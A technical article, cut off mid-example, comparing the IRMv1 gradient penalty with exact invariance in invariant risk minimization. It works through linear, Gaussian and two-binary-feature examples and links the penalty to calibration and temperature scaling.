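# Where the IRMv1 penalty and exact invariance disagree

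## Invariant risk minimization and its gradient penalty

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is a method for training a predictor on data from several sources so that it stays accurate on data from a new source. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed it in two forms in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). The first is a constrained optimization problem that states what they meant by invariance but is very hard to solve. The second, IRMv1, replaces the constraint with a penalty, added to the training loss, on one derivative per data source. Practitioners train with IRMv1, but the literature often uses the name IRM for both forms, as Kamath, Tangella and colleagues pointed out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021). The two forms can select different predictors, even on problems small enough to solve by hand.

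IRMv1 remains in use. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) lists five later works that build on its penalty. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) used it to train text classifiers on three datasets, each with three kinds of misleading cue added. When they reversed the cue at test time, IRMv1 beat ordinary training in all nine cases, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points of accuracy. They had varied the strength of the cue in the training data, which is the condition under which IRM should work, and they still describe its practical value for language tasks as debated.

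### Environments, risk and spurious features

The usual example is an image classifier that distinguishes cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can reach a low training error using only the colour of the landscape, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. Landscape colour is a spurious feature because its relation to the label depends on where the photographs come from. The shape of the animal is an invariant feature because its relation to the label is the same everywhere.

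Researchers usually shuffle all their data together before training, which hides the differences between sources by discarding the record of where each photograph came from. Arjovsky and colleagues keep the sources separate and call each one an environment, meaning one of several distributions over the same inputs X and labels Y. In their example, 80% of the cows in one environment stand on pasture, compared with 90% in the other, which might be a different country. A green background predicts "cow" in both environments, but not equally well, and that difference is the only evidence IRM can use to identify the background as spurious.

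A predictor f maps inputs to outputs, and a loss function measures how far an output lies from the label Y. The risk R_e(f) is the expected loss of f in environment e, and E_e denotes an expectation in that environment. All squared-loss numbers below use half squared error, (f − Y)²/2. The goal is a predictor whose worst risk is low across all environments, including unsampled ones. The default method, empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average training loss regardless of which environment each point came from.

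The cow example has a weakness as a test case, which Arjovsky concedes in his doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021). With unlimited data, ERM would learn to use the animal's shape, since shape predicts the label perfectly and background only about nine times in ten. ERM fails here because a very large network is fit to too few pictures. Isolating the effect of the objective requires a case where the spurious feature predicts the label better than the invariant one, however much data there is.

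### A linear example

The 2019 paper supplies such a case. For a positive number s, let

X1 ~ N(0, s)

Y = X1 + N(0, s)

X2 = Y + N(0, 1)

where the second argument is a variance and the noise terms are independent. X1 is a cause of Y, and X2 is an effect of it. One training environment has s = 10 and the other has s = 20. The best linear fit depends on which features one regresses on:

| Features used | Best fit, s = 10 | Best fit, s = 20 | Half squared error (s = 10; s = 20) |
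|---|---|---|---|
| X1 alone | 1 · X1 | 1 · X1 | 5; 10 |
| X2 alone | 0.952 · X2 | 0.976 · X2 | 0.476; 0.488 |
| X1 and X2 | 0.091 · X1 + 0.909 · X2 | 0.048 · X1 + 0.952 · X2 | 0.455; 0.476 |

For general s, the regression on X2 alone has coefficient s/(s + ½), and the regression on both features has coefficients 1/(s + 1) on X1 and s/(s + 1) on X2. Only the regression on X1 has the same coefficient in both environments, but its error is more than ten times that of the others.

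ERM on the pooled data, with equally many points from each environment, gives 0.0625 · X1 + 0.9375 · X2. Weighting the environments differently changes little, since every mixture of the two leaves a coefficient between 0.909 and 0.952 on X2. If a new environment fixes X2 at one million, an intervention that Arjovsky and colleagues explicitly allow, the ERM predictor outputs about 937,500, while the labels are still mostly single-digit numbers. The rule f = X1 is unaffected, and it is the only linear rule whose risk stays bounded over all the environments they consider.

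The rule that outputs 0 for every input also has the same (empty) set of coefficients in every environment, but it is useless. A sensible objective therefore has to combine invariance with low risk.

### The exact objective and IRMv1

To state invariance for predictors more general than linear rules, split the predictor in two. A representation φ maps the input to features, and a classifier w maps the features to an output (the word "classifier" covers regression too), so that f = w∘φ. The exact objective is:

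minimize Σ_e R_e(w∘φ) over φ and w,

subject to: in every training environment e, no function of φ(X) has a lower risk than w.

A predictor that satisfies the constraint is exactly invariant. The constraint compares w with every function of the features, linear or not. For squared error, the best such function is the conditional expectation E_e[Y | φ(X)], so a common best classifier exists exactly when these expectations agree across environments wherever the features overlap. The same holds for the logistic loss. In the linear example, φ = X1 meets this condition because E_e[Y | X1] = X1 in both environments. φ = X2 does not, because the expectation is 0.952 · X2 in one environment and 0.976 · X2 in the other.

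The trouble is computational. Each constraint contains an optimization problem of its own, which one would have to solve again after every change to φ. IRMv1 avoids this:

minimize Σ_e [ R_e(f) + λ · g_e² ] over f,

where g_e is the derivative of R_e(w · f) with respect to the number w, taken at w = 1.

Here f is the entire predictor, typically a neural network, and w is reduced to a single number that multiplies its output. Arjovsky and colleagues call w a "dummy" classifier because it stays fixed at 1 throughout training. The derivative g_e is zero when scaling all the outputs slightly up or down would leave the risk in environment e unchanged to first order. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the risk.

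### Four replacements

IRMv1 differs from the exact objective in four places, and each can cause a disagreement of its own.

| Exact objective | IRMv1 | Section on the consequences |
|---|---|---|
| w may be any function | w is a single number | "What a zero penalty requires of a predictor"; "A non-invariant predictor of two binary features with zero penalty" |
| w is optimal in each environment | the derivative g_e is zero | "How the choice of loss changes the result" |
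| the constraint holds exactly | a violation costs λ · g_e² | "How the scale of the predictor changes the penalty" |
| true distributions | finite samples | "Rare inputs and finite training data" |

Arjovsky and colleagues arrived at the single number after fixing problems with earlier penalties. They began with linear classifiers on several features and penalized the squared distance between w and the best linear classifier in each environment. This fails on the linear example with features (X1, c · X2) and w = (1, 0), where the desired answer is c = 0. For any other c, the best classifier at s = 10 puts a coefficient of 0.909/c on the second feature to undo the scaling. The penalty therefore grows without bound as c approaches zero but is zero at c = 0, so gradient methods cannot follow it to the answer. Arjovsky and colleagues then penalized how much w violates the normal equations, the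 linear equations whose solution is the least-squares fit. This penalty is a smooth polynomial, but multiplying φ by a tiny constant and dividing w by the same constant brings it close to zero without changing the predictor. Fixing w prevents this rescaling.

They then proved that for linear predictors, testing with a single fixed number is equivalent to testing with a fixed vector. Kamath and colleagues showed more generally that a linear classifier on any number of features accepts exactly the same predictors as a scalar one. These include every exactly invariant predictor, and sometimes others. The difference therefore comes from restricting the classifier from arbitrary functions to linear ones. The scalar constraint requires only that multiplying f by a constant does not lower the risk in any environment. Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, explain the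 difference through small changes to the outputs of f that must leave the risk in each environment unchanged to first order. Under the exact constraint, the change may be any function of the output, so for squared loss the average label at each output value must equal that value. Under the scalar constraint, the change must be proportional to the output, which gives only one equation per environment, averaged over all the outputs.

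For a convex loss, such as squared or logistic loss, R_e(w · f) is convex in w, so its derivative g_e at w = 1 is zero exactly when 1 is the best multiplier. But when g_e is only close to zero, the violation of invariance may not be small. The natural measure of a violation is the excess risk, meaning how much re-optimizing the classifier in one environment would lower the risk there. The same excess risk can come with a large or small g_e, depending on the loss and on the scale of f.

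How much a small violation matters depends on λ. At λ = 0, IRMv1 is ERM, and as λ goes to infinity it becomes the scalar constraint. In between, a predictor can keep a nonzero g_e if the reduction in risk outweighs the penalty. Huh and Baidya object that approximating the hard constraint in this way means raising λ without limit during training, which makes training unstable and slow. In the sample code that accompanies the 2019 paper, the penalty is weighted 100,000 times as heavily as the error. Kamath and colleagues wrote in 2021 that nobody had a principled way to choose λ, and that the original image experiments had selected their settings using accuracy in the test environment, which would not be available in practice. Grunenwald and colleagues still report that λ needs careful calibration when the misleading cue carries real meaning, as an actor's name does in a film description.

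The true distributions are unknown, so training estimates both the risk and g_e from samples. Squaring a noisy estimate of g_e would inflate the penalty by the variance of the noise. The 2019 paper avoids this by computing the derivative on two separate random batches from the same environment and multiplying the results, which gives an unbiased estimate of g_e². Sampling also disturbs the exact constraint, because two finite datasets almost never have identical conditional averages, even for a truly invariant feature.

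### The question left open in 2019

Arjovsky and colleagues knew that a linear classifier might be too weak a test. Their example is a representation that maps every input to 0. All linear classifiers then output 0, so the penalty is zero in every environment. Yet if the labels do not average to zero, the best function of this constant feature outputs their mean, so the predictor is not exactly invariant. This case did not worry them because the risk term would rule it out for its high risk. More generally, they expected that minimizing the risk would lead to a φ for which the fixed classifier was optimal among all functions. But they left open whether some non-invariant predictor could have both low risk and a small penalty.

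There was reason to doubt that the risk term would select the invariant predictor. In the linear example it strongly favours X2, the spurious feature, because using X2 lowers the training error more than tenfold. If the penalty does not exclude a predictor that uses a spurious feature, its low risk counts in its favour. Two years later, Kamath and colleagues found a predictor like this in a problem with two binary features. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) concludes more generally that IRMv1 will favour such a predictor whenever its training loss is lower than that of the invariant one.

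IRMv1 can fail because its penalty differs from exact invariance or because exact invariance also accepts the wrong predictor, and these cases call for different remedies. The penalty can be exactly zero for a predictor that exact invariance rejects, as with the two binary features, and then no choice of λ helps. It can also be small but nonzero for such a predictor. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) constructed a predictor that matches the best invariant one on almost all the training data and behaves like ERM far away from that data. A hard constraint would exclude this predictor, but at a finite λ the penalty adds very little to its loss. They also proved that when spurious features vary along at least as many dimensions as there are training environments, a linear predictor that uses them can satisfy the exact constraint. Both objectives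 then accept the wrong predictor, so a penalty closer to exact invariance would not help. On finite samples, IRMv1 can even do better than the exact constraint. Kamath and colleagues argue that the exact constraint probably has no solution there, while the penalty at a moderate λ allows small mismatches and can still lead to a useful predictor.

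## What a zero penalty requires of a predictor

The IRMv1 penalty vanishes when g_e is zero in every training environment. What this demands of f follows from the loss. For half squared error, the risk of the rescaled predictor is R_e(w · f) = ½ · E_e[(w · f − Y)²]. Differentiating with respect to w and setting w = 1 gives

g_e = E_e[(f − Y) · f].

With squared loss, the IRMv1 penalty for environment e is zero exactly when E_e[f · Y] = E_e[f²]. Unless f is zero everywhere, the multiplier of f with the lowest risk in environment e is E_e[f · Y] / E_e[f²], so a zero penalty means that this multiplier is 1.

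For binary labels T in {0, 1} the usual choice is the logistic loss. Here f is a score on the log-odds scale, and the sigmoid function σ(f) = 1/(1 + e^(−f)) converts it into the predicted probability that T = 1. The loss is log(1 + e^f) − T · f, and the same steps give

g_e = E_e[f · (σ(f) − T)].

Both formulas average the prediction error after multiplying it by the output f. Errors at some inputs can therefore cancel errors at others.

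### One equation per environment

The cancellation is easier to see after grouping inputs by their output. Write m_e(z) = E_e[Y | f = z] for the average label among the inputs to which f assigns the value z. For half squared error,

g_e = E_e[f · (f − m_e(f))].

The scalar constraint requires only this one average to be zero in each environment, whereas exact invariance requires m_e(z) = z at every output z. This is because an optimal classifier outputs E_e[Y | φ(X)], and averaging that over all inputs with the same output z gives m_e(z) = z. Conversely, if m_e(z) = z for every z in every environment, f itself can serve as the representation, with the identity as the classifier. No function of f has lower risk than the identity in any environment, so f is exactly invariant. For the logistic loss, the condition becomes E_e[T | f = z] = σ(z).

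A predictor with 50 distinct outputs thus has to satisfy 50 equations per environment under exact invariance, and one under the scalar constraint. Two outputs are enough to show the difference. Let f output 1 or 2 with equal probability in both of two environments. In the first, the labels average 1 where f = 1 and 2 where f = 2, so f is right on average at each output. In the second, they average 3 where f = 1 and 1 where f = 2. There

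g_e = ½ · 1 · (1 − 3) + ½ · 2 · (2 − 1) = −1 + 1 = 0.

The penalty is zero in both environments, even though f ranks its inputs in the wrong order in the second. Replacing f with the correct averages would lower the risk there by 1.25, but multiplying f by a constant would not lower it.

### Calibration in every environment

In statistics, the condition m_e(z) = z is called calibration. A predictor is calibrated if, for example, the event happens in 90% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 0.9. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder et al., 2021) extends the definition to several environments by requiring it to hold in each one. Suppose a classifier gives some patients a 0.9 probability of illness, and 85% of those patients are ill in one hospital but 95% in another. If equal numbers of these patients were pooled from the two hospitals, the classifier would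 look calibrated at 0.9, but the difference between the hospitals suggests that it relies on something specific to each.

Under this definition, the exactly invariant predictors are those calibrated in every training environment. For regression, Wald and colleagues also require the predicted variance to be correct, but only the condition on the mean matters here.

They also use a looser definition, under which f is invariant if E_e[Y | f = z] agrees across environments, whether or not it equals z. The two definitions are close because, if these averages agree, the best function of f for predicting Y is the same in every environment, and applying it to f gives a calibrated predictor whose squared error is no higher in any environment. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (Yoshida and Naganuma, 2024) gives the example of a model whose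 predicted probabilities are off by 0.1 in the same direction in every environment. The model uses no spurious features, and the same correction fixes it in every environment. IRMv1 penalizes this kind of error too. In the linear example, f = 2 · X1 has the same relation to Y in both environments, but g_e is 20 at s = 10 and 40 at s = 20.

Wald and colleagues compared the IRMv1 penalty with calibration error on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits printed in red or green, where colour predicts the label in training and the relation reverses at test time. They trained 100 classifiers with each of ERM, IRM and their own calibration objective. On held-out data from the training environments, they then computed the penalty and the expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins and averages the gap between predicted and observed frequencies. Lower values of both went with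 higher accuracy in the test environment, but the correlation was much stronger for calibration error (−0.92) than for the IRMv1 penalty (−0.59).

Yoshida and Naganuma found that raising λ improved calibration in the test environment on Colored MNIST. But they also trained on three image datasets whose environments differ in rotation, artistic style or the collection the photographs came from, stopping early so that the methods would have comparable test accuracy. There, the variance of the calibration error across environments averaged 31.1 for IRMv1 and 13.4 for ERM. Most of that difference came from one dataset, where the figures were 66.0 and 18.0. Their measure is also coarser than the condition itself, because two environments can have the same calibration error while f is miscalibrated at different outputs in each.

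Arjovsky and colleagues ran a similar check in the 2019 paper, plotting the frequency of the label against the network's output with one curve per environment. After IRMv1 training on Colored MNIST, the curves were closer together than after ERM, but they still separated at extreme outputs. They attribute this to the small number of samples there. They also note that a linear classifier could not produce some of the curves, a kind of mismatch that a single multiplier cannot detect.

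### Several classes and a single temperature

With several classes, f returns one score z_k per class, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities p_k. Arjovsky and colleagues multiply all the scores by the same dummy classifier. The loss on one example is then log Σ_k e^(w · z_k) − w · z_Y, where z_Y is the score of the correct class, and differentiating at w = 1 gives

g_e = E_e[Σ_k p_k · z_k − z_Y].

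The penalty is zero when the sum of the class scores, weighted by the model's own probabilities and averaged over examples, equals the average score of the correct class. With two classes and scores (0, f), this reduces to the logistic formula above.

Multiplying every score by w is the same as dividing it by 1/w, so 1/w plays the role of the temperature in temperature scaling. *Know What You Don't Know*, a 2025 study of models that grade steps of reasoning, describes this standard recalibration method, which divides the scores by a single temperature chosen on validation data. *Local Temperature Scaling for Probability Calibration* (2020) derives the best temperature by comparing the same two quantities, the probability-weighted scores and the scores of the correct classes.

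The derivative can also be zero at only one temperature, because the second derivative in w is the average variance of the scores under the predicted probabilities, which is positive unless the scores of each example are all equal. *SupportCal* (2026), which calibrates language models without labelled data, uses a similar proof to show that the derivative of its own weighted loss has exactly one zero if the target answers score above average, and that otherwise the best temperature is infinite.

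For a classifier, the scalar constraint holds when a temperature fitted separately in each environment would always equal 1. This is a weak test because a temperature makes all the probabilities sharper or flatter together and never changes the order of the classes for any input. In the binary case, it always leaves a probability of ½ at ½. Isotonic regression, the other recalibration method in *Know What You Don't Know*, may apply any nondecreasing function to the score, so it could find errors that a temperature misses. Exact invariance is stricter still, since it requires that no function of the scores, monotone or not, can lower the risk in any environment.

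### Why more features do not tighten the constraint

Giving a linear classifier more features does not strengthen the test. Kamath and colleagues prove that the test accepts the same predictors with a linear classifier on any number of features d as with a single number. The proof starts with the fact that every exactly invariant predictor satisfies the scalar constraint.

Let f = w∘φ, where w is optimal among all functions of φ in every environment. Then f passes the scalar test, meaning that no multiple c · f has a lower risk than f in any environment, because c · w is also a function of φ and so cannot have a lower risk than w. The argument requires only that c · w be an allowed classifier, so it also holds for linear classifiers. Any predictor that passes the linear test in d dimensions therefore passes the scalar one.

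For the other direction, suppose a predictor f satisfies the scalar constraint, and let φ(x) = f(x) · u, where u is a unit vector in d dimensions. The values of φ all lie on one line, so every linear classifier on φ returns a multiple of f. The constraint makes f the best multiple of itself, so the classifier u, which returns f, is optimal among all linear classifiers.

The lemma holds because the constraint requires only that f pass for some representation, and f itself can always serve as that representation. Extra linear capacity therefore rejects no additional predictors, even though for a fixed representation a linear classifier on two features must satisfy more conditions than a scalar. In the linear example, if φ keeps both X1 and X2, no coefficients are optimal in both environments. A stricter test has to use nonlinear functions of the output.

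The inclusion is strict, and constant predictors show this most simply. Under half squared error, a predictor that outputs the constant c has

g_e = c · (c − E_e[Y]).

With the loss ½(f − Y)², the penalty of a constant predictor f = c in environment e is zero at the calibrated choice, c = E_e[Y], and also at c = 0, which the 2019 paper considered. If the labels average 4 in every environment, the null predictor f = 0 has zero penalty, but its risk is 8 higher than that of f = 4. The same problem occurs with the logistic loss, where f = 0 means a predicted probability of ½ and has zero penalty even if 90% of the labels are 1.

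Suppose the labels average 4 in one environment and 6 in another, and X carries no information about Y. No exactly invariant predictor exists, because the best output is 4 in the first environment and 6 in the second, whatever the representation. The null predictor still satisfies the scalar constraint, as it does for any data, so the constraint always has at least one solution, even when the data has no invariant relation.

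### Linear predictors and intersecting ellipsoids

For a linear predictor f(x) = v · x, the derivative is g_e = v · ∇R_e(v) by the chain rule, where ∇R_e(v) is the gradient of the risk with respect to v. Theorem 4 of the 2019 paper states that, for convex differentiable risks, this product is zero in every environment if and only if v = Φᵀw for some matrix Φ and some vector w that is optimal among linear classifiers on Φx in every environment.

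The proof also shows which representations work. Varying w produces every coefficient vector orthogonal to the nullspace of Φ (the input directions that Φ discards). If v has the lowest risk among these vectors, the gradient at v must lie in the nullspace, so it is orthogonal to v. Conversely, if every environment's gradient at v is orthogonal to v, some Φ discards all the gradient directions and keeps v.

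In the linear example, the gradient at v = (1, 0) is (0, −s). It is nonzero because adding some X2 would lower the training risk in both environments. But it is orthogonal to v, so the theorem applies, and the representation has to discard the direction (0, 1), leaving only X1.

For squared loss, each condition g_e = 0 is a quadratic equation in v. Its solutions form an ellipsoid that passes through the origin and the least-squares solution of environment e, centred halfway between them. Arjovsky and colleagues drew the predictors that satisfy the constraint as the intersection of these ellipsoids. Each ellipsoid has d − 1 dimensions, and each further environment usually reduces the dimension of the intersection by one. The intersection can consist of separate pieces, one of which contains v = 0. The problem is therefore not convex, and the result of training can depend on where it starts.

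The linear example is small enough to find the intersection by hand. The expectations it needs are E_e[X1²] = s, E_e[X1 · X2] = s, E_e[X2²] = 2s + 1, E_e[X1 · Y] = s and E_e[X2 · Y] = 2s. Substituting f = v1 · X1 + v2 · X2 into the formula for g_e gives

g_e = s · A(v) + v2²,

where A(v) = v1² + 2v1v2 + 2v2² − v1 − 2v2.

If g_e is zero at both s = 10 and s = 20, subtracting one equation from the other gives A(v) = 0. Then v2² = 0 as well, so v2 = 0, and A reduces to v1² − v1. The only solutions are v = (0, 0) and v = (1, 0). Any two different values of s give the same solutions, and adding more environments of this kind doesn't change them.

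With only one environment, many more predictors would have zero penalty. The ellipse for s = 10 passes through all three regressions in the earlier table for that environment, which use X1 alone, X2 alone and both features together, because rescaling a least-squares fit on any set of features cannot reduce its error. The ellipse for s = 20 passes through its own three fits, and the only fit the two environments share is (1, 0). The s = 20 ellipse encloses the s = 10 ellipse and touches it at the two solutions.

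The pooled ERM predictor, (0.0625, 0.9375), lies between the two ellipses. Its derivatives are 0.29 at s = 10 and −0.29 at s = 20, so its outputs should shrink slightly in the first environment and grow slightly in the second. The derivatives sum to zero because no rescaling improves a predictor that already minimizes the total risk. They are small even though the predictor relies almost entirely on X2, which matters once λ is finite. The derivatives are much larger halfway between the two solutions, at (0.5, 0), where g_e is −2.5 at s = 10 and −5 at s = 20.

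### When the two conditions coincide

Both solutions of the linear example are exactly invariant, and this follows from a property of Gaussian data. Suppose that in each environment X and Y are jointly Gaussian with mean zero and that f is linear. Then f and Y are jointly Gaussian too, and the average label at a given output is a straight line through the origin:

E_e[Y | f] = (E_e[f · Y] / E_e[f²]) · f.

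The slope is the best multiplier from the start of this derivation. If g_e = 0, the slope is 1 and E_e[Y | f] = f, so f is calibrated. One equation is enough because a line through the origin has only one unknown. The null predictor is also calibrated, since its output of 0 equals the mean of Y. Under these conditions the scalar constraint and exact invariance accept the same linear predictors. In the example, minimizing the risk then selects (1, 0), which has a total risk of 15 over the two environments, compared with 30 for the null predictor.

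Each of the assumptions matters. If we add 3 to every label in the linear example, Y no longer has mean zero. The predictor f = X1 still has g_e = 0 in both environments, because the shift contributes only −3 · E_e[X1], which is zero. But the labels now average 3 more than the output at every value of X1, so the line has an intercept, which does not affect the penalty. In this example the risk term corrects the error, because f = X1 + 3 also has zero penalty and its risk is 4.5 lower in each environment.

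Linearity of f is the more important assumption, because practitioners train IRMv1 with neural networks. Keep the original labels and consider predictors of the form f = a · X1 + c · X1³, which use only the invariant feature. With the Gaussian moments E_e[X1²] = s, E_e[X1⁴] = 3s² and E_e[X1⁶] = 15s³, the condition g_e = 0 becomes

a² − a + 3c · (2a − 1) · s + 15c² · s² = 0.

Requiring this at s = 10 and s = 20 gives two equations in two unknowns. Besides the solutions with c = 0, the equations have a solution at about a = 1.232 and c = −0.00976. This predictor has exactly zero penalty in both environments but is far from calibrated: at X1 = 10 its output is about 2.6, while the labels there average 10. A third value of s would rule it out, though a predictor with more free coefficients could satisfy all three equations.

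The cubic predictor has risks of about 5.3 and 13.5, higher than the 5 and 10 of f = X1, so the risk term keeps training from selecting it. But with binary features, a zero-penalty predictor can have a lower training risk than the invariant one.

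## A non-invariant predictor of two binary features with zero penalty

Kamath and colleagues built their counterexample by reducing Colored MNIST to two bits, X1 for the digit's shape and X2 for its colour. Both bits and the label Y take the values +1 and −1 with equal probability. In environment e, X1 differs from Y with probability α and, independently, X2 differs from Y with probability β_e. Only β_e varies between environments, so X1 is the invariant feature and X2 the spurious one.

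Two correlations simplify the algebra:

a = E_e[X1 · Y] = 1 − 2α

b_e = E_e[X2 · Y] = 1 − 2β_e

In every environment, E_e[Y | X1] = a · X1, so the predictor a · X1 is exactly invariant. The only other exactly invariant predictor is f = 0. One can check this by going through the ways of grouping the four possible inputs. If a grouping lets X2 influence the output, the average label in at least one group changes with β_e.

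The main example has α = 0.1 and two training environments with β = 0.2 and β = 0.25. X1 matches the label 90% of the time, and X2 matches it 80% of the time in the first environment and 75% in the second. The invariant feature X1 is therefore the better predictor, and X2 only adds some information to it, whereas in the Gaussian example the spurious feature was by far the better predictor.

### The four odd solutions

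Negating X1, X2 and Y together leaves the distribution unchanged, so it makes sense to look first at odd predictors, those with f(−x) = −f(x). An odd predictor has only two free outputs, f(1, 1) and f(1, −1), and one can always write it as f = v1 · X1 + v2 · X2. For half squared error, g_e = E_e[f²] − E_e[f · Y]. Both bits square to 1 and E_e[X1 · X2] = a · b_e, which gives

g_e = v1² + v2² − a · v1 + b_e · v2 · (2a · v1 − 1).

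If this is zero for two different values of b_e, the part that multiplies b_e and the part that does not must each be zero:

v1² + v2² = a · v1

v2 · (2a · v1 − 1) = 0

The second equation holds if v2 = 0, and then the first gives v1 = 0 or v1 = a. These are the two exactly invariant predictors. The second equation also holds if v1 = 1/(2a), and then the first gives v2² = ½ − 1/(4a²). So there are up to four odd predictors with zero penalty:

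- f = 0
- f = a · X1
- f = X1/(2a) + X2 · √(½ − 1/(4a²))
- f = X1/(2a) − X2 · √(½ − 1/(4a²))

Kamath and colleagues present this derivation in an appendix and credit it to Léon Bottou, a co-author of the 2019 paper. The square root is real only if a² ≥ ½, and at a² = ½ both solutions that use X2 coincide with a · X1. Separate solutions therefore exist only when α is below 0.1464 or above 0.8536, so X1 must be quite reliable for an odd predictor that uses the unreliable X2 to have zero penalty.

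Call the solution with the plus sign f1. At α = 0.1 we have a = 0.8, and

f1 = 0.625 · X1 + 0.331 · X2.

ERM on the two training environments, equally weighted, gives 0.692 · X1 + 0.246 · X2. The predictor that satisfies the scalar constraint thus relies more on the spurious feature than the unconstrained ERM predictor does.

### How the errors cancel

The table shows the average label and each predictor's output when X1 = 1. It omits the other two inputs because negating both bits negates every entry.

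| Input | Average label, β = 0.2 | Average label, β = 0.25 | ERM | a · X1 | f1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 = 1, X2 = 1 | 0.946 | 0.929 | 0.938 | 0.8 | 0.9557 |
| X1 = 1, X2 = −1 | 0.385 | 0.500 | 0.446 | 0.8 | 0.2943 |

f1 is too confident when the features agree, since it outputs 0.9557 where the labels average 0.946 or 0.929. When the features disagree it is not confident enough, at 0.2943 against 0.385 or 0.5. Each of its outputs identifies one input, so calibration would require every one of them to match the average label, and none does in either environment.

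The penalty is still zero because these errors cancel in g_e. At β = 0.2, the features agree in 74% of cases:

0.74 · 0.9557 · (0.9557 − 0.9459) = +0.0069

0.26 · 0.2943 · (0.2943 − 0.3846) = −0.0069

At β = 0.25 the features agree in 70% of cases, and the two terms are +0.0182 and −0.0182. The errors are larger where the features disagree, but those inputs are rarer and f1's outputs on them are small, so its slight overconfidence on the common inputs offsets those errors. Scaling f1 up would bring it closer to the labels where the features disagree and move it further from the labels where the features agree, with no net gain in either environment.

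The excess risk is not zero. Re-optimizing the classifier on f1 would lower the risk by 0.0011 at β = 0.2 and by 0.0066 at β = 0.25. These are small amounts, and the damage in training is correspondingly hard to see. It becomes visible when the relation between X2 and Y reverses:

| Predictor | Risk at β = 0.2 (training) | Risk at β = 0.25 (training) | Risk at β = 0.7 (test) | Risk at β = 0.9 (test) |
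|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.150 | 0.161 | 0.260 | 0.304 |
| a · X1 (exact objective) | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| f1 (scalar constraint) | 0.151 | 0.167 | 0.316 | 0.382 |
| f = 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

At β = 0.9, f1 has a loss of 0.38, which is more than twice the exactly invariant predictor's 0.18 and also worse than ERM. Kamath and colleagues mistakenly report an ERM loss of 0.28 for this environment. The ERM predictor they give has a loss of 0.28 at β = 0.8 and 0.304 at β = 0.9. Jin, Mu and colleagues (2024) recomputed the example in *Invariant Correlation of Representation with Label* and report 0.30 for ERM, with the same losses as Kamath and colleagues for the other two predictors.

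The output of f1 always has the sign of X1, because its coefficient on X1 is larger than its coefficient on X2, so thresholding it at zero gives 90% accuracy in every environment. The coefficient on X1 is the larger in magnitude at every α for which f1 exists, except in the degenerate cases α = 0 and α = 1, because the squared coefficients are 1/(4a²) and ½ − 1/(4a²), and the first is larger whenever a² < 1. ERM also follows X1 in this example. However, f1's confidence is wrong. At β = 0.9 it outputs 0.9557 for inputs whose labels average 0, and 0.2943 for inputs whose labels average 0.976. Accuracy alone does not distinguish f1 from ERM or the invariant predictor.

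### Why more environments do not help

People usually hope a wrong predictor that passes the test in two environments will fail it in a third. The cubic predictor in the Gaussian example does fail in a third, but f1 still passes.

The probability of a case (x1, x2, y) in environment e is the product of ½, the probability of x1 given y, and the probability of x2 given y. Only the last factor depends on the environment, and it equals either β_e or 1 − β_e. The expectation of any fixed function of the data is therefore affine in β_e, so its graph against β_e is a straight line. For a fixed predictor f, g_e is such an expectation, and Kamath and colleagues state the result as a proposition. A straight line that is zero at two points is zero everywhere, so a predictor with zero penalty at β = 0.2 and β = 0.25 has zero penalty at every β between 0 and 1, including 0.9, where it does badly.

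In the (v1, v2) plane, each environment's condition g_e = 0 is an ellipse, as in the linear example, and the ellipses for β = 0.2 and β = 0.25 cross at the four odd solutions. The ellipse for any other β passes through the same four points. Even infinitely many environments with infinitely many samples would leave f1 in place, as long as they differ only in β_e. (Environments that depart slightly from this family come up in "Rare inputs and finite training data".)

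Exact invariance avoids this weakness because it compares conditional averages of the label across environments. At X1 = X2 = 1, the average label is (a + b_e)/(1 + a · b_e), which is not affine in b_e and takes a different value in each environment, so two environments are enough to reject f1.

The affine argument does not depend on squared loss. It also holds for the logistic loss, for which Kamath and colleagues also found a non-invariant predictor with zero penalty.

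### When the risk term selects f1

Zero penalty makes f1 a candidate, and the risk term then chooses among the candidates. For any predictor with g_e = 0, E_e[f²] equals E_e[f · Y], and the risk reduces to

R_e(f) = ½ · (1 − E_e[f · Y]).

For a · X1, E_e[f · Y] = a². For f1, it is ½ + b_e · √(½ − 1/(4a²)). Write b for the mean of b_e over the training environments. Then f1 has the lower total training risk when ½ + b · √(½ − 1/(4a²)) > a², which simplifies to

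b > a · √(2a² − 1).

At α = 0.1 the right-hand side is 0.423, so f1 wins whenever X2 disagrees with the label less than about 29% of the time on average. The training environments have b = 0.55, well above 0.423. If b is negative enough, the solution with the minus sign wins by the same argument.

*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* uses a second pair of environments, again with α = 0.1 but with β = 0.11 and β = 0.4, which differ much more than the first pair. The mean of b_e is 0.49, and f1 still has a lower average risk than the invariant predictor a · X1, 0.169 compared with 0.18. The risk of f1 is 0.121 at β = 0.11 and 0.217 at β = 0.4, so it does worse than the invariant predictor in the second environment, but its gain in the first is larger. Spreading the environments further apart therefore does not remove the problem by itself.

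Both predictors have zero penalty, so f1 has the lower value of the IRMv1 objective at every λ, a relation that *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* calls dominance. Which predictor has the lower value depends on how the risk term weights the environments. If it gave the environment with β = 0.4 three times the weight of the other, b would fall to 0.345, and a · X1 would have the lower risk. IRMv1 has no rule for choosing these weights, since both environments look equally legitimate in training.

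### Predictors that are not odd

The cutoffs 0.1464 and 0.8536 determine when an odd predictor other than 0 and a · X1 has zero penalty. They do not cover predictors whose outputs at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) differ in absolute value. A neural network need not be odd, and a non-odd predictor can outperform the invariant one at values of α where f1 does not exist.

Take α = 0.2 with β = 0.1 and β = 0.2. The invariant predictor is 0.6 · X1, with a risk of 0.32 in every environment. Compare it with

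f(1, 1) = 0.778, f(−1, −1) = −0.423, f(1, −1) = 0.541, f(−1, 1) = −0.541.

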